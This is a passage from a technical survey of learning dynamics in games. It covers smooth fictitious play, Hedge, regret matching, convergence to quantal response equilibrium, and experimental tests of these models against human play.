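A guarantee against arbitrary opponents limits how fast λ can grow. Faure and Benaïm prove that smooth fictitious play is Hannan consistent if λ goes to infinity no faster than t^ν for some ν below 1. They call this *vanishingly smooth fictitious play*, and their theorem covers many smoothing functions other than entropy.

For softmax, the known bounds for Hedge show where the limit comes from. Setting λ = t^ν is the same as using Hedge with a learning rate of t^(ν−1). With payoffs between 0 and 1, average regret after t rounds is then at most about

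(ln n)/t^ν + 1/(8ν t^(1−ν))

The first term comes from choosing too randomly, and the second from reacting too strongly to single rounds. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.44 for ν = 0.1, 0.013 for ν = 0.5 and 0.056 for ν = 0.9. At ν = 1, the second term stays at 1/8 however many rounds are played.

Faure and Benaïm give an example in which regret remains when λ = t. It uses the alternating opponent who beat fictitious play in every round, with the same payoffs and starting belief (1/3 on heads and 2/3 on tails).

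After an even number of rounds, tails is ahead in the player's record by 1/3 of a round. After an odd number, heads is ahead by 2/3 of a round. The difference in average payoff is therefore about 1/(3t) or 2/(3t), and multiplying by λ = t gives 1/3 or 2/3, however long the game has lasted. The opponent always plays the side that is behind, so the player's chances of matching are

heads: 1/(1 + exp(1/3)) ≈ 0.417

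tails: 1/(1 + exp(2/3)) ≈ 0.339

The player earns 0.378 per round on average, while always choosing heads would earn 0.5, so average regret stays at 0.122. With λ = √t, the differences passed to softmax are below 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, and the player wins almost half the time. With λ = t², these differences grow without limit, and the player eventually loses almost every round, as in fictitious play.

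If λ = ηt with a small η, this opponent causes a regret of about η/8. The discrete-round error in Hedge's bound allows at most that much regret, so the bound cannot be improved much.

### Hedge in zero-sum games

When Hedge's learning rate η is fixed, so that λ = ηt, some opponents can leave it with regret, but two Hedge players in a zero-sum game do better. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* states the usual result that their average play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, and that a small enough η makes the error as small as desired.

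Leslie and Collins's theorem implies that this error goes to zero for any fixed η, since (ln n)/(ηt) does. The sum of the two players' average regrets also goes to zero, because in a zero-sum game it equals the total they could gain by best responding to each other's records. In one simulation by Bailey and colleagues, with ten actions per player, summed regret grew roughly like √t, so average regret fell roughly like 1/√t.

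Day-to-day play behaves very differently. Take a zero-sum game with a fully mixed Nash equilibrium (x*, y*), and measure the distance of the current strategies from it by

D = KL(x*‖x) + KL(y*‖y)

Under continuous-time Hedge, x(a) grows at the rate η[u(a, y) − u(x, y)], and player 2's probabilities follow the corresponding rule. Substituting these rates gives

dD/dt = −η[u(x*, y) − u(x, y*)]

In a fully mixed equilibrium, all of a player's actions give the same expected payoff against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Both terms in the brackets therefore equal the value of the game, and D never changes.

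In matching pennies, where the players choose heads with probabilities p and q, a constant D means that p(1 − p)q(1 − q) is constant. If play starts at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, then q must be 0.9 or 0.1 when p next passes 0.5.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues combine this constant with the fact that a region of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves under Hedge, when volume is measured in differences between the actions' scores. The volume stays the same because a player's scores change in response to the opponent's strategy and not to the player's own. Since D is constant, the score differences also stay bounded. A theorem by Poincaré then implies the cycling described earlier, in which almost every path keeps returning close to its starting point.

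If a two-player zero-sum game has no fully mixed equilibrium, the probability of playing actions that no equilibrium uses falls to zero, and play keeps moving among the remaining actions. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that Hedge can converge only if the game has a single Nash equilibrium and it is pure.

Discrete rounds push play outwards. In one round, player 1's part of D changes by

ln Σ x(a) exp(ηu(a, y)) − ηu(x*, y)

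By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm is at least ηu(x, y). Player 2's part has a similar bound, and the two bounds sum to zero by the same argument as before. D therefore can't fall, and it rises unless, for each player, all actions earn the same payoff. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, use a lower bound of this kind to show that play moves away from fully mixed equilibria. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* extends the result to networks and proves that play approaches the boundary of the strategy space for any fixed learning rate.

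This drift can be slow. In matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1 and η = 0.1, a small deviation from one half grows by about 0.125% per round, so it doubles about every 555 rounds.

### Day-to-day play between the extremes

If λ = t^ν, the softmax scores z follow an equation that includes both smooth regret matching and Hedge. On the clock τ = ln t,

dz/dτ = λu − (1 − ν)z

The term with −z, which pulls play towards uniform probabilities, has full strength at ν = 0 and vanishes at ν = 1. When the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is uniform, as in matching pennies, the distance D from above satisfies

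dD/dτ ≤ −(1 − ν)D

This is the calculation for Hedge with the fading term added, and it uses the fact that uniform play has the highest entropy. In continuous time, D therefore falls at least as fast as 1/t^(1−ν), and day-to-day play converges for every ν below 1.

In discrete rounds, the outward push competes with this pull. In matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1, each round multiplies a small deviation from one half by about

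1 − (1 − ν)/t + 1/(8t^(2−2ν))

In late rounds, the deviation shrinks if ν is below 1/2, because the pull is stronger than the push, and grows if ν is above 1/2, because the push is stronger.

Random draws lead to the same threshold. If the opponent tosses a fair coin each round, the difference between the frequencies of heads and tails after 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 0.01. With λ = t^(1/4) = 10, the player's probability of heads is between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time. With λ = t^(3/4) = 1,000, the player puts more than 90% probability on one side more than 80% of the time. A λ that grows faster than √t can thus remove regret and bring the records to Nash equilibrium while current strategies remain almost pure.

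| Growth of λ | Regret against any opponent | Average play in two-player zero-sum games | Day-to-day play in the same games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At most (ln n)/λ in the long run | Converges to the QRE | Converges to the QRE |
| Without limit, at most t^ν with ν < 1 | Vanishes | Converges to the set of Nash equilibria | No general theorem; in matching pennies with λ = t^ν, the threshold is ν = 1/2 |
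| ηt (Hedge) | About η/8 can remain | Converges to the set of Nash equilibria | Moves away from a fully mixed equilibrium |

### The distance between QRE and Nash equilibrium

Another approach is to fix λ at a high value and accept a result that is only close to a Nash equilibrium. A common measure of closeness in zero-sum games is the *duality gap*, the total the two players could gain by best responding to each other's current strategies. A softmax player with M actions loses at most (ln M)/λ compared with a best response, so the gap at a QRE is at most (ln M + ln N)/λ if the opponent has N actions.

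In *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization in continuous games*, Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026) prove that this rate is the best possible up to a constant factor. They do so by splitting the worst-case gap into two single-player problems. For example, suppose the player in such a problem has one good action and 999 others that each earn 5.42/λ less. Each bad action is unlikely, but together they have a probability of 82%, so the player loses 4.42/λ on average. The upper bound is 6.91/λ.

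In this example the payoffs depend on λ. In a fixed game the gap can close much faster. If the good action is better by 1 at every λ, the loss at high λ is about 999 exp(−λ). *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) proves a related result for games with any number of players. If the QREs converge to a Nash equilibrium in which every unused action earns strictly less than the used ones, the probability of the unused actions shrinks faster than 1/λ.

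For mixed equilibria, the gap is generally proportional to 1/λ, because softmax gives actions unequal probabilities only when their payoffs differ. In the asymmetric matching pennies game, the row player chooses Bottom twice as often as Top at the Nash equilibrium. Softmax produces that ratio only if Bottom earns (ln 2)/λ more than Top. The two players' possible gains from deviating at the QRE total 0.32 at λ = 1 and 0.046 at λ = 10, and they approach 0.46/λ as λ grows.

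Nguyen and colleagues also study games in which players choose from a continuum, such as the points on a circle. If the payoff near the best choice falls by cx²/2 at a distance x from it, softmax gives approximately a bell curve with variance 1/(λc). The average loss is then c/2 times this variance, or 1/(2λ), whatever c is. This agrees with their result that, in smooth games whose equilibria use finitely many points and meet certain regularity conditions, the gap is (d₁ + d₂)/(2λ) plus terms of order 1/λ², where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of dimensions in which the players choose. For rougher payoffs, their upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor, and they leave open which is correct.

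### Finding a QRE quickly

Smooth regret matching approaches the QRE of a zero-sum game slowly, and a rule that forgets old rounds at a constant rate can be much faster. If each player chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(z(a)), one such rule is

z ← (1 − η/λ)z + ηu

The scores stop changing when z = λu, which is the QRE condition. But the rule can overshoot. For example, in matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1, small deviations from the QRE grow by 1.6% per round when λ = 100 and η = 0.4.

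Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, prevent this by adding a prediction step. Both players first calculate where the update would take them, then return to their old scores and update those using the payoffs against the predicted strategies. With the same numbers as before, deviations now shrink by 2.3% per round. Each player needs only the payoffs of their own actions, not the full payoff matrix or the opponent's choices.

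Cen and colleagues prove that the current strategies converge to the QRE at a linear rate, meaning that the error falls by a constant factor per round. For payoffs of bounded size, the number of rounds needed is roughly λ times the logarithm of the desired precision, and it depends only logarithmically on the number of actions. With ten actions per player, λ = 461 guarantees a duality gap below 0.01 at the QRE. More generally, reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the game has many Nash equilibria.

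The uniform guarantee is an advantage over *optimistic Hedge*, which also uses a prediction but has no entropy term. The average play of optimistic Hedge reaches a duality gap of order 1/T after T rounds. Its current strategies also converge in zero-sum games with a unique Nash equilibrium, but *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) points out that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

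*Magnetic mirror descent*, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022, reaches a QRE at a linear rate without a prediction step. It pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference strategy, the "magnet", which is uniform play for an ordinary logit QRE. Its guarantee requires a learning rate proportional to 1/λ or lower to prevent overshooting, so the number of rounds grows like λ² instead of λ.

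Later methods remove the remaining gap without changing λ. *Slingshot Perturbation to Learning in Monotone Games* (2023) also pulls players towards a reference strategy, but from time to time it replaces this strategy with the current one. If play converges, the two coincide and the pull disappears, so the limit can be an exact Nash equilibrium. The error after T rounds is of order (ln T)/√T with full feedback and (ln T)/T^(1/10) with noisy feedback. Ignoring the logarithm, reducing the error tenfold with noisy feedback takes ten billion times as many rounds.

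*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* uses averages differently. In each round, a standard algorithm generates a strategy, and the player plays the average of all those generated so far. If the opponent does the same, the payoffs against the opponent's latest generated strategy in round t are t times the payoffs observed in that round minus t − 1 times those observed in the previous round. The player can feed these payoffs into the algorithm as usual, and the guarantee for average play becomes a guarantee for current play. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes the best attainable convergence rate for two-player zero-sum games as not yet fully understood.

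Outside zero-sum games, it is harder to get close to Nash equilibrium by raising the sensitivity λ. The convergence theorem of Sun and colleagues covers many kinds of games, but they acknowledge that it requires too much entropy for the QRE to approximate a Nash equilibrium. Raising λ afterwards can make play jump to a different QRE, as in the stag hunt.

### Regret matching and fictitious play without smoothing

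Regret matching removes all regret without any λ, but this doesn't ensure that day-to-day play reaches a Nash equilibrium. Whether it does in potential games was an open question for two decades. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, show that it can at least be extremely slow. They construct two-player games with m actions per player and identical payoffs for both players, in which regret matching needs at least m^(cm) rounds, for some constant c > 0, to come reasonably close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds even if both players start with uniform play.

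The delay comes from negative regrets. Regret matching ignores an action until its regret becomes positive, even if that action is now the best one. If an action has a summed regret of −1,000 and gains 0.5 per round, the player won't use it for 2,000 rounds. In the constructed games, these delays keep growing. The record of play still approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error of ε after about 1/ε² rounds. But the strategies used in each round can take a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε to reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium.

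The variant *regret matching+* resets negative summed regrets to zero after every round, so players can return to an action as soon as it starts to do better. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it reaches an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in every potential game within O(1/ε⁴) rounds, or O(1/ε²) if the summed regrets stay bounded.

Fictitious play can also converge slowly. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) reviews the known results for zero-sum games. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the duality gap of the players' empirical frequencies falls like 1/√t over t rounds. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this in 2014 with a game in which unfavourable tie-breaking makes convergence exponentially slow, and in 2025 Wang constructed a game where the rate is 1/t^(1/3).

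Markakis and Santorinaios propose moving the records towards the best responses by the step that most reduces the duality gap, instead of by 1/(t + 1). In rock–paper–scissors, suppose both players start at rock. The best step puts two thirds of the weight on paper, and paper and scissors are then equally good replies. If the players break the tie in favour of paper, the best step is zero and they are stuck. In an actual run, a rounding error broke the tie and play continued. To avoid getting stuck, their final method always takes a step of at least some small δ. It reaches a duality gap of order 1/T after T rounds, with a constant that depends on the game.

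When a zero-sum game has many Nash equilibria, fictitious play may never converge to a single one. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives an example in which the row player wants to match the column player's side of a coin, and the column player also has a safe option. The table shows the row player's payoffs, and the column player loses the same amounts.

| | Heads | Tails | Safe |
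|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Tails** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

If the row player chooses heads with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, the safe option is best for the column player, and every such probability is part of a Nash equilibrium. But while the column player uses the safe option, both of the row player's actions earn the same, so the one that was ahead in the record stays ahead. If that action is heads, the row player keeps choosing it until heads makes up more than 3/4 of the record. The column player then switches to tails, which eventually makes the row player switch too, and the share of heads falls again. These swings never stop, but each takes longer than the last because going from 1/4 to 3/4 triples the number of rounds played.

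Moon proves that a player's record cannot converge to a single point under any tie-breaking rule if four conditions hold:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated action.
- The player's equilibrium strategies fill a region with positive volume in the space of that player's strategies.
- All of these strategies are fully mixed.
- The player's initial record lies outside the region, or the player starts with no record at all.

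The second condition fails in almost every game with random payoffs, since such games have a single Nash equilibrium. It can hold in games with more structure, such as the one above.

Smooth regret matching does settle in this game. At every λ, the game has a single QRE, in which the row player chooses heads half the time. At λ = 10, the column player takes the safe option 86% of the time. As λ increases, that share approaches 100% while the row player stays at one half, so the QREs converge to one of the game's infinitely many Nash equilibria.

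## Tests against observed play, 1995 to 2026

Experiments can test two separate claims: that the frequencies of people's choices look like a QRE, and that people get there by applying softmax to their average regrets. Most fits of QRE use only the frequencies, which many learning rules could produce, so a test of the learning rule also has to use the order in which people made their choices.

### Refitting earlier experiments

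McKelvey and Palfrey tested QRE in 1995 on data from other researchers' experiments. They used maximum likelihood, which means choosing the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. They also converted all payoffs to US cents at 1982 prices, so that λ would have the same units in every game. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, recomputed their estimates for this game from a 1995 experiment by Jack Ochs:

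| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Ochs paid the two roles at different rates, so the row player's 4 points were worth as much money as the column player's 1 point. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time, as they would if the 4 were a 1, and the column player chooses Left 20% of the time.

| Rounds | Observed: Top, Left | Fitted QRE: Top, Left | Estimated λ |
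|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 0.616, 0.383 | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 0.610, 0.405 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 0.614, 0.301 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | 0.500, 0.200 | Infinite |

For 48 rounds, the row players chose Top more than half the time. QRE predicts this own-payoff effect, but Nash equilibrium does not. In rounds 33 to 48, the fitted QRE is within half a percentage point of the observed frequencies of both Top and Left. In the first 16 rounds, it overstates Top by 9 points, but Nash equilibrium is 17 points off for Left.

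In the last four rounds, both row and column players chose their worse action more often than their better one, so the infinite λ estimated for those rounds doesn't mean that they had learned to choose precisely. When column players choose Left 28.5% of the time, Top earns 1.14 points on average and Bottom 0.72, yet the row players chose Top less than half the time. No positive λ produces such choices, and the estimate is infinite because the Nash equilibrium, which the QREs approach as λ grows, fits them best. Turocy also fitted softmax to the payoffs implied by the opponents' observed frequencies, which gives λ = 0 for these rounds.

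McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for two zero-sum games were lower. They found λ ≈ 1.3 in O'Neill's 1987 experiment, where each player had four actions, and λ ≈ 0.25 in Rapoport and Boebel's 1992 experiment, where each had five. At these values, a ten-percentage-point rise in an action's chance of winning makes it 3.3 times as likely relative to the others in O'Neill's game and a third more likely in Rapoport and Boebel's. O'Neill's game is a weak test of QRE against Nash equilibrium because their predictions are close. Both players choose the first action 40% of the time in the Nash equilibrium, while in the QRE at λ = 1.3 one player chooses it 36% of the time and the other 43%.

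### QRE against other equilibrium concepts

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, ran experiments to compare QRE with four other stationary concepts. Their subjects were 864 students at the University of Bonn, divided into 108 independent groups of eight. Each student played one of 12 games for 200 rounds, always in the same role, and was randomly matched with others in the group. Every game had two actions per player and a single, fully mixed Nash equilibrium.

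Besides Nash equilibrium and QRE, they tested three less familiar concepts:

- In *action-sampling equilibrium*, players best respond to a small random sample of their opponents' actions.
- In *payoff-sampling equilibrium*, players take one sample of payoffs for each of their own actions and choose the action with the higher total.
- In *impulse balance equilibrium*, players feel an impulse towards the other action whenever it would have earned more. The impulse is as large as the forgone payoff, with losses counted double, and expected impulses in the two directions are equal.

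The article ranked impulse balance first, QRE fourth and Nash equilibrium last. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*, found errors in its calculations. They corrected the errors and concluded that Nash equilibrium fits worst and that the other four concepts fit about equally well.

The original λ was far too high, which put the QRE predictions close to the Nash equilibria. The next table uses λ = 1, a round number rather than a fitted value. The observed frequencies for the six constant-sum games come from *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2012).

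| Game | Nash: Up, Left | QRE at λ = 1: Up, Left | Observed: Up, Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.043, 0.628 | 0.079, 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.182, 0.727 | 0.155, 0.573 | 0.217, 0.527 |
| 3 | 0.273, 0.909 | 0.167, 0.763 | 0.163, 0.793 |
| 4 | 0.364, 0.818 | 0.274, 0.729 | 0.286, 0.736 |
| 5 | 0.364, 0.727 | 0.306, 0.653 | 0.327, 0.664 |
| 6 | 0.455, 0.636 | 0.416, 0.606 | 0.445, 0.596 |

Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games: Reply*, accepted the corrections but disputed the conclusion that the concepts were tied. In their tests, both sampling concepts fitted significantly better than QRE over all games, while impulse balance did so only in the non-constant-sum games. They also objected to QRE's free parameter, λ. Brunner and colleagues' estimates of λ ranged from 0 to 3.62 across data sets, so QRE gives no definite prediction until someone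 fits λ, whereas impulse balance has no parameter to fit.

The two sides also disagreed about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Brunner and colleagues found that, in data from other experiments, QRE and the sampling concepts outperform impulse balance once they include loss aversion, as impulse balance does. Selten and colleagues replied that this result didn't hold for the 108 groups. In those groups, including loss aversion made Nash equilibrium and both sampling concepts fit worse and made no significant difference to QRE overall.

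Selten and Chmura made the other six games by adding a constant to the row player's payoffs when the column player chooses Right, and to the column player's payoffs when the row player chooses Up. A player's own choice doesn't affect whether they receive this bonus, so the bonus cancels in softmax. Logit QRE and smooth regret matching therefore predict the same play with and without it. But in five of the six pairs of games, row players chose Up more often when there was a bonus, which counts against QRE at any λ. The share choosing Up rose from 16% to 25% in one pair and from 29% to 37% in another. Up gives the column player the bonus, so some row players may have been trying to cooperate. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since only six groups played each of these games.

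### Could QRE fit anything?

A close fit to observed play is weak evidence for QRE if the shocks to payoffs are unrestricted, because Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can then fit any data. To illustrate their construction, suppose action a earns 1 less than action b. Let a's shock be +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, which averages zero, and let b have no shock. The player then chooses a, the worse action, 90% of the time. A similar construction works for any frequencies in any finite game, even if every action's shock has the same distribution, as long as the shocks can be correlated.

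Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed regular QRE in reply to an early version of this argument. It requires better actions to be more likely, so the last four rounds of Ochs's experiment would be evidence against it. Logit QRE is even more restrictive, because changing λ only moves the prediction along a curve (or, in some games, a few separate curves).

This restricts the data more in some games than in others. Haile and colleagues discuss a zero-sum game with three actions per player, whose data McKelvey and Palfrey had fitted. In a QRE of this game, each player almost never chooses one risky action unless λ is very low. Varying λ can split the remaining probability between the other two actions in almost any proportion, as long as the Nash action is more likely, so in practice the fit adjusts one number, λ, to match one observed frequency.

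Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across games while holding the distribution of shocks fixed. Under this restriction, if a change in payoffs makes one of two actions more attractive relative to the other, people must choose it more often. Data can contradict this prediction whatever form the noise takes, so researchers can use it to test quantal response without assuming softmax.

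In 2018, Goeree and Louis proposed *M equilibrium*, which has no noise distribution. It requires that players choose actions more often the better they believe them to be, and that their beliefs rank the actions in the same order as the true expected payoffs do. Players therefore needn't maximise exactly or hold correct beliefs. M equilibrium predicts a set of choices and a set of beliefs instead of a single point.

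In Ochs's game, Top is better when the probability of Left is above 20%, and Right is better when the probability of Top is above 50%. M equilibrium allows choices with Top above 50% and Left between 20% and 50%. These cover 15% of all possible combinations and include the observed frequencies in every block except the last. Regular QRE allows the same choices in this game but also requires correct beliefs. In an M equilibrium, a row player may expect Left 90% of the time when the true figure is 37%, because Top is the better action in both cases. An experimenter could tell the two concepts apart here only by asking players what they expect.

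### Does λ stay fixed?

Smooth regret matching has a constant λ, but researchers who fit QRE usually estimate a new one for each version of an experiment. Haile and colleagues review studies that kept it fixed. Capra and co-authors used one distribution of shocks to explain behaviour in several versions of the "traveler's dilemma", a game in which two players name claims and the player with the lower claim earns a reward. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey tested a fixed distribution in 2002 and rejected it. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games, and suggested that the noise grows with the payoffs.

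Several studies also report that the best-fitting λ changes as players gain experience. In Ochs's game it falls slightly and then doubles to 3.31. However, a single estimate can be far from the true value. Turocy simulated 100 experiments of 50 plays each, in which the players always used the QRE at λ = 1.5. The estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2, and half of them were below 1.05 or above 1.88. Ochs's 16-round blocks contain many more choices, so the rise in his game is less likely to be due to chance.

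A change in the estimated λ doesn't prove that the players' sensitivity changed. Under smooth regret matching, records are short and erratic in early rounds and play has not yet reached a QRE, so fitting a QRE to those rounds can give a λ that no player is using.

A more direct check is to apply the learning rule to Ochs's averages. Column players had chosen Left 37% of the time by round 16, 38% by round 32 and 35% by round 48. With a fixed λ, row players who respond to these records should choose Top about equally often in each of the three later blocks, and more than half the time. They chose it 57%, 61% and 46% of the time, which would require a λ of 1.3, then 1.8, then a negative value. The same calculation for the column players gives steadier but much higher values of 7.2, 7.5 and 5.9, so no single λ fits both roles. However, the calculation treats all players in a role as one person,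 and their individual records would have differed.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that one λ for both roles didn't fit their data from games where each player had two actions, and proposed a separate λ for each player. The zero-sum convergence theorems still hold when the players' λs differ.

### Which learning rules predict people's choices

Chmura and colleagues used the data from all 864 students to compare learning rules. They asked whether simulated groups end up with the same frequencies as the real ones, and how well each rule predicts a person's next choice from that person's own history. They tested four main rules:

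- **Impulse matching.** After each round, the player adds the forgone or avoided loss in payoff to a running total for whichever action was better, then chooses actions in proportion to these totals. Losses count double.
- **Action sampling.** The player best responds to a random sample of opponents' past actions.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The player chooses each action in proportion to the total payoff it has earned so far.
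- **Self-tuning experience-weighted attraction (EWA).** The player applies softmax to a weighted average of each action's payoffs. Forgone payoffs get half weight if they were at least as high as the payoff earned, and otherwise none. Old rounds lose weight when opponents change their behaviour.

Impulse matching resembles regret matching, but it never subtracts anything from an action's total. Suppose a player earns 1 for matching an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time. A player using regret matching eventually chooses heads in nearly every round, while one using impulse matching chooses it 70% of the time. Softmax on average regret also gives 70% if λ is about 2.1. If the opponent permanently switches to heads 90% of the time, the player's share of heads eventually rises to 90% under impulse matching but only to 84% under softmax with the same λ.

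In the simulations, impulse matching came closest to the real frequencies, followed by action sampling. Self-tuning EWA had a mean squared distance 18 times that of impulse matching. Its simulated players chose each action about half the time in every game. Chmura and colleagues suggest that these players were adapting to one another's inaccurate histories.

The ranking changed when the rules had to predict individual choices. Self-tuning EWA was best, scoring 0.637 on a scale from −1 to 1 where a 50–50 prediction scores 0.5, and impulse matching came second. These were the only two rules that beat a forecast using the observed average frequencies, and both use forgone payoffs.

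Softmax on plain average regret was not among the rules tested, but its resting point is the logit QRE, which we can compare with the same observed frequencies. Over the 12 games, the mean squared distance from the observed averages is about 0.026 for Nash equilibrium, 0.005 for the QRE at λ = 1, and 0.004 for the simulated averages of impulse matching and action sampling. Smooth regret matching could therefore match average play almost as well as the best rules tested, if it gets close to its resting point within 200 rounds.

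The plain softmax rule is less likely to predict the order of people's choices. Students repeated their previous action 74% of the time, compared with about 60% if they had all drawn their actions independently at the average frequencies for their game and role. Differences between people could account for part of the gap, since a student who strongly prefers one action repeats it often. But the rule, unlike Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure, has no built-in tendency to repeat the last action.

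Regret also improved predictions in a wider set of experiments. In *Predicting Human Interactive Learning by Regret-Driven Neural Networks*, Marchiori and Warglien (2008) collected data on 21 games with two to five actions per player and at least 100 rounds. They used a simple neural network that takes the game's payoffs as inputs and outputs a probability for each action. After each round, the network shifts towards the action that would have been best, in proportion to the regret. Regret here is the shortfall from the best action in that round, not an average over the whole game.

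Each model was fitted to 20 of the games and then used to predict play in the remaining one. The regret-driven networks predicted better than reinforcement learning, self-tuning EWA and Nash equilibrium in most games. They also clearly beat the same kind of network without the regret term. Before adjusting for the number of parameters, the most accurate model was *normalised fictitious play*, which also uses regret and has two free parameters. It had done no better than its rivals in an earlier comparison on 10 of the same games, where its parameters came from other data. Marchiori and Warglien (2011) later described the regret-driven network and fictitious play as about equally accurate.

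### Inferring payoffs from regret

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, turn the problem around. They observe people's choices and try to work out an unknown payoff, such as what a click is worth to an advertiser. For each possible value x, they calculate the average regret the player would have had if x were the true payoff. Their estimate is a weighted average in which values that imply less regret count for more:

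x̂ = Σ x exp(−λ regret(x)) / Σ exp(−λ regret(x))

In one session of Selten and Chmura's first game, column players chose Left 68% of the time and row players chose Up 11% of the time. The row player's payoff for Up–Left was 10, but it can be estimated from these frequencies as if it were unknown. Assuming a Nash equilibrium gives an estimate of 13.7, and the whole number with the lowest regret is 13. Regret rises steeply above 13 but slowly below it, so lower values are more plausible than higher ones. Quantal regret with λ = 3 gives an estimate of 10.2.

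Quantal regret applies the exponential formula to a whole sequence of play rather than to single actions, as QRE does. It also doesn't require equilibrium or require players to respond to one another's noise, so the analyst can study one player at a time and take the others' actions as given.

Nisan and Noti tested the method on all 108 groups and on their own experiment with 120 people bidding for advertising slots. The auctions used either the VCG rule, under which bidding one's true value is always optimal, or the GSP rule, which is common in practice. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins to each bidder. The table shows root-mean-square errors.

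| Method | 2×2 games | VCG auctions | GSP auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 3.41 | 6.46 | 9.73 |
| Lowest regret | 3.25 | 6.26 | 8.02 |
| Quantal regret | 2.29 | 4.22 | 5.09 |

(For GSP auctions, the table shows the better of two equilibrium methods.)

Some of the improvement may come from averaging rather than from a better account of behaviour. In the 2×2 games, Nisan and Noti considered only payoffs from 0 to 22, and a weighted average avoids extreme estimates within that range. Half of the games were constant-sum. When Nisan and Noti used this fact and combined both players' regrets, the lowest-regret method did better than quantal regret in the constant-sum games.

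The results support the idea that people keep their regret low, but they don't show which rule people use to do so. In the session above, the row players' regret at the true payoffs was about 0.33 points per round, on earnings of about 9. Smooth regret matching with λ = 1 allows long-run regret of up to 0.69, and the bound for regret matching in this game is 1.0 after 200 rounds, so the observed regret is consistent with either rule.
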